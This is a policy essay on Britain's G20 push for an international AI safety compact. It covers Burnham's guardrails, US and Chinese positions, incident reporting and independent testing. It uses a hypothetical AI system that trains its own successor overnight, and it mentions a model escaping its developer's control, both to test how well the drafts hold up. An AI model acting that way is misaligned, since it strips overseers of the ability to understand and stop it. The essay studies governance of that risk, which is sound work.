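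The timetable has three fixed points:

- Before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.
- At Miami, the United States hands the presidency to Britain.
- On 27 and 28 November 2027 the leaders meet again, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

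Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government promises to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk fines. The bill mainly covers organisations that hackers attack, rather than companies that train AI models. A data centre would therefore have a legal deadline for reporting a break-in, while the developer of the model that caused it would have only a non-binding request to be "quick".

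Britain would be more persuasive abroad if it already required something of London-based Google DeepMind. A short law on reporting AI incidents would probably be enough. Parliament could reasonably wait, since it might write definitions into law that other countries then reject, but the definitions in a short law would be easy to amend.

### Washington, Beijing and the Miami summit

On 1 September, before a meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that the objection was to any body that could write rules, whatever the rules. Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. According to Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), the meeting approved American-backed guidelines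 for "flexible" governance, and China signed on.

None of Burnham's guardrails needs a new institution. Existing national institutes or private auditors could do the checking, and six American companies agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord of September. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX" but has acknowledged some of the risks. Burnham told the committee that "guardrails" was Trump's word. Washington might therefore accept all four guardrails if they are too vague to constrain American companies.

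As of early December, the Miami summit has not yet taken place. As host, the United States has the most influence over the text. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments cite its language when they act at home and that an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech. If the leaders in Miami endorse a sentence against new oversight bodies, Britain will spend its presidency working around it. Keeping such a sentence out may be the most useful thing Burnham can do there.

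China's position on the compact has to be inferred from its record. It accepted the September guidelines, so it will join a G20 text that requires little. It prefers the UN, so in return for accepting a stronger text, it might ask for a reference to the UN and help for developing countries. The United States would dislike the reference to the UN. The two governments were already moving apart at last summer's AI meetings, judging by the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

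### Whether to go ahead without them

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China. This is hard to dispute for any limit on development, because in the earlier example, members of a group gained from pacing only if the group held more than half of frontier capability. Without the American and Chinese developers, the G20 has Mistral, Cohere and a few others, plus whatever influence Britain has over Google DeepMind.

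The case for going ahead rests on the other things a compact could do. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and argues that Britain should help. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have bodies like the AI Security Institute, often set up with British help. These bodies could start comparing test results and exchanging incident reports straight away.

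The G20 has also gone ahead without the United States before. In November 2025 the Trump administration boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg and objected to a joint declaration, but all the other leaders except Argentina's adopted one anyway. A few days later Trump said that South Africa would not be invited to Miami. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reports that Burnham described Britain to the UN as America's closest ally, so he would probably be much more reluctant to risk a similar response.

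Burnham hopes to repeat for AI what the G20 did under Gordon Brown in 2009, when its leaders agreed to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. But by 2009 the banks had already failed, so nobody needed persuading of the danger. The leaders also created a new institution, the Financial Stability Board, and Washington now opposes that kind of step for AI.

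The board could still be useful to Burnham because it already exists. Around the start of September, its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. Britain could ask the board to collect reports of AI incidents at banks, which would give the compact a practical function without requiring a new body.

Britain could partly avoid the choice between waiting for the United States and China and leaving them out. It could start incident reporting with willing governments in early 2027, and write the limit on development so that it applies only once both countries have joined.

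### The compact, step by step

#### Is the concern already public?

The concern is public, at least in Britain. Burnham read out parts of the institute's letter in Parliament and published it the same day. He also said that people at the labs, including Anthropic, were worried and wanted governments to intervene. The compact can therefore focus less on the warning than the 2023 extinction sentence did.

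They still have to choose which danger to name. Recursive self-improvement worries Burnham most, but cyberattacks are easier to agree on because members have suffered them. Burnham told the committee that organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Burnham also thought AI tools had enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though investigators were still examining it.

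A text about cyberattacks would attract more governments, but it could easily become one about better passwords and faster patches. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that the British government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. Burnham has since created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, so he can now settle the disagreement. If the British draft lists many risks in no particular order, he probably hasn't settled it.

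#### Does the forum cover the developers?

The G20 does very well on the home-government measure used earlier, since its members include the home state of every developer in that comparison except the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Taiwan is not a member, and the Netherlands is represented only through the EU, but these gaps matter more for controls on chips than for promises about models.

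The G20 normally works by consensus, so any of the countries that give it such good coverage can block a text. Companies are not members, but the United States has already brought them in. Sam Altman and Jensen Huang attended the North Carolina meeting in person, and Elon Musk joined by video.

Burnham could ask only governments to sign the compact, or add a separate part for developers to sign. The separate part seems better because governments that won't regulate their labs can't promise how those labs will behave. It could also bring in Google, Meta and xAI, which stayed out of the Paris Call. The organisers should worry if they are announcing how many countries have joined instead of which developers have.

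#### Would the wording settle a case nobody foresaw?

Suppose a lab uses an AI system only for its own research. One night the system finds a much better way to train models and starts training its successor. It hasn't broken any rules or hacked anyone. In the morning, the engineers could shut it down, but they cannot explain why the new method works.

The first guardrail requires that people be able to tell when the AI is going wrong and to step in. They can step in, but they may not be able to tell when it is going wrong. The AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). So no developer can be sure that its next model will meet a strict reading of the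 guardrail, though an off switch is enough to meet a loose one. American and Chinese officials would each be tempted to use the loose reading at home and the strict one abroad.

The other guardrails do not settle the matter. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the lab may decide it has no "incident" to report. Independent experts must be able to check the system, but the lab doesn't have to wait for them. It could even cite the fourth guardrail to justify secrecy, because it would be keeping a powerful model away from bad actors. Burnham gave this reading some support when he told the committee that developers should concentrate such models "in the hands of good actors".

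All four guardrails describe how things should be, but a developer also needs to know what to do when one isn't met. The drafters could add a required action, such as stopping the successor's training until outsiders have examined it. They would lose some support, but they can find out how much before the summit by presenting this case to officials in Washington and Beijing and to two or three labs. If the answers differ, the wording isn't ready, even if everyone says they like it.

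#### Is there a limit that rivals can see?

Burnham's firm limit is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He described a tipping point at which the development of AI could involve "little or no human at all". Rivals would argue endlessly about what counts as "little". "No human" is clearer, but a lab could satisfy a rule against it by paying one person to approve whatever the AI systems propose.

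The drafters could leave control as a principle, which nearly every government would accept, or tie it to an event that outsiders can confirm, such as the independent test suggested earlier for models above an agreed score. Observers can check whether later drafts change "control" to "appropriate control" or "meaningful control" without defining the added word. If they do, someone involved probably found the original wording inconvenient.

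#### Who does what, and by when?

The only hint of a date in the guardrails is the word "quick" in the promise about incidents. The guardrails require developers to report but do not specify to whom, and they name no employer for the independent experts. Governments have almost no role beyond hearing about the risks. Only the British government has dated tasks, the first of which is for its institute to publish the standards before Miami.

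A year is also a long time to wait. If the recent trend in OpenAI's perplexity scores continues, models will pass in about six months through the whole range where its chief scientist expects new transformative abilities. Labs will have bought chips and planned training runs for 2028 before the leaders meet in Manchester, so a promise made there may come too late to change those purchases and plans.

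Britain could set dates during the year instead of leaving everything to the final weekend. By March, for example, each developer might name a person responsible for incident reports, and by June governments might exchange their first reports. This would please people who want results but give opponents more chances to refuse. The publication of the standards is an early test of how serious Britain is. A delay of a few days would mean little, but standards that omit the dates and who must meet them would be a bad start.

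#### Who checks?

The AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the latest British budget allocated another £500 million to a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access has been under threat.

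Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the labs would improve the experts' access but could also make them more dependent on the labs. At the hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. A company can have good security reasons for redactions, but if it alone decides what to remove, its rivals can't rely on what remains.

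The drafters have to decide who pays the experts, who can dismiss them and who controls what they publish. American and Chinese labs will probably not admit inspectors from the other country, so each government may have to choose inspectors for its own labs and publish their findings in a common format. This would be much weaker than international inspection, but it would create no new institution for the US government to oppose. The arrangement will have failed if the reports contain only favorable findings or appear after the model is in use.

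### A possible purpose, and who would sign it

Here is an illustration by the author, which no government has proposed:

> People must be able to understand, check and stop any AI system that helps to build more capable ones. Before a developer uses a new model that exceeds an agreed score for AI research, independent experts will test it and publish their findings. If a model escapes its developer's control, the developer will tell its home government within 24 hours, and that government will warn the others.

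The lab with the overnight discovery could infer from this that the successor must not join the research until experts have tested it. The first sentence also gives the engineers a reason to stop the training, since they don't understand what the system is doing, though a lawyer might dispute that reading. The 24-hour limit comes from Britain's cyber bill, so British officials would find it hard to call it impractical.

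The following predictions about changes to the wording are guesses based on what each party has signed or refused before.

| Change to the wording | Would probably gain | Would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Developers "are encouraged to" arrange tests | United States, Meta, xAI | Few signatures, but most of their value as evidence |
| Auditors hired by the developer do the testing | United States and the companies in its September accord | Governments that want public evaluators |
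| A new international agency does the testing | Some signers of the Call for Control | United States, and China if inspectors enter its labs |
| Governments keep incident reports to themselves | United States and China | Middle powers that want early warning |
| The UN also receives the reports | China and many developing countries | United States |
| Members also promise help with computing power | India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa | United States, if the help includes advanced chips |
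| No AI system may do AI research | Many signers of the Statement on Superintelligence | Every frontier developer, and with them both main powers |

Britain should defend the word "before" most firmly. It could accept auditors chosen by the companies, as long as the auditors can publish their findings without the companies' permission, and it could leave the UN out or bring it in to win over one power or the other. But if a lab can use the model first and test it later, the model may have helped to build its successor by the time anyone reads the findings.
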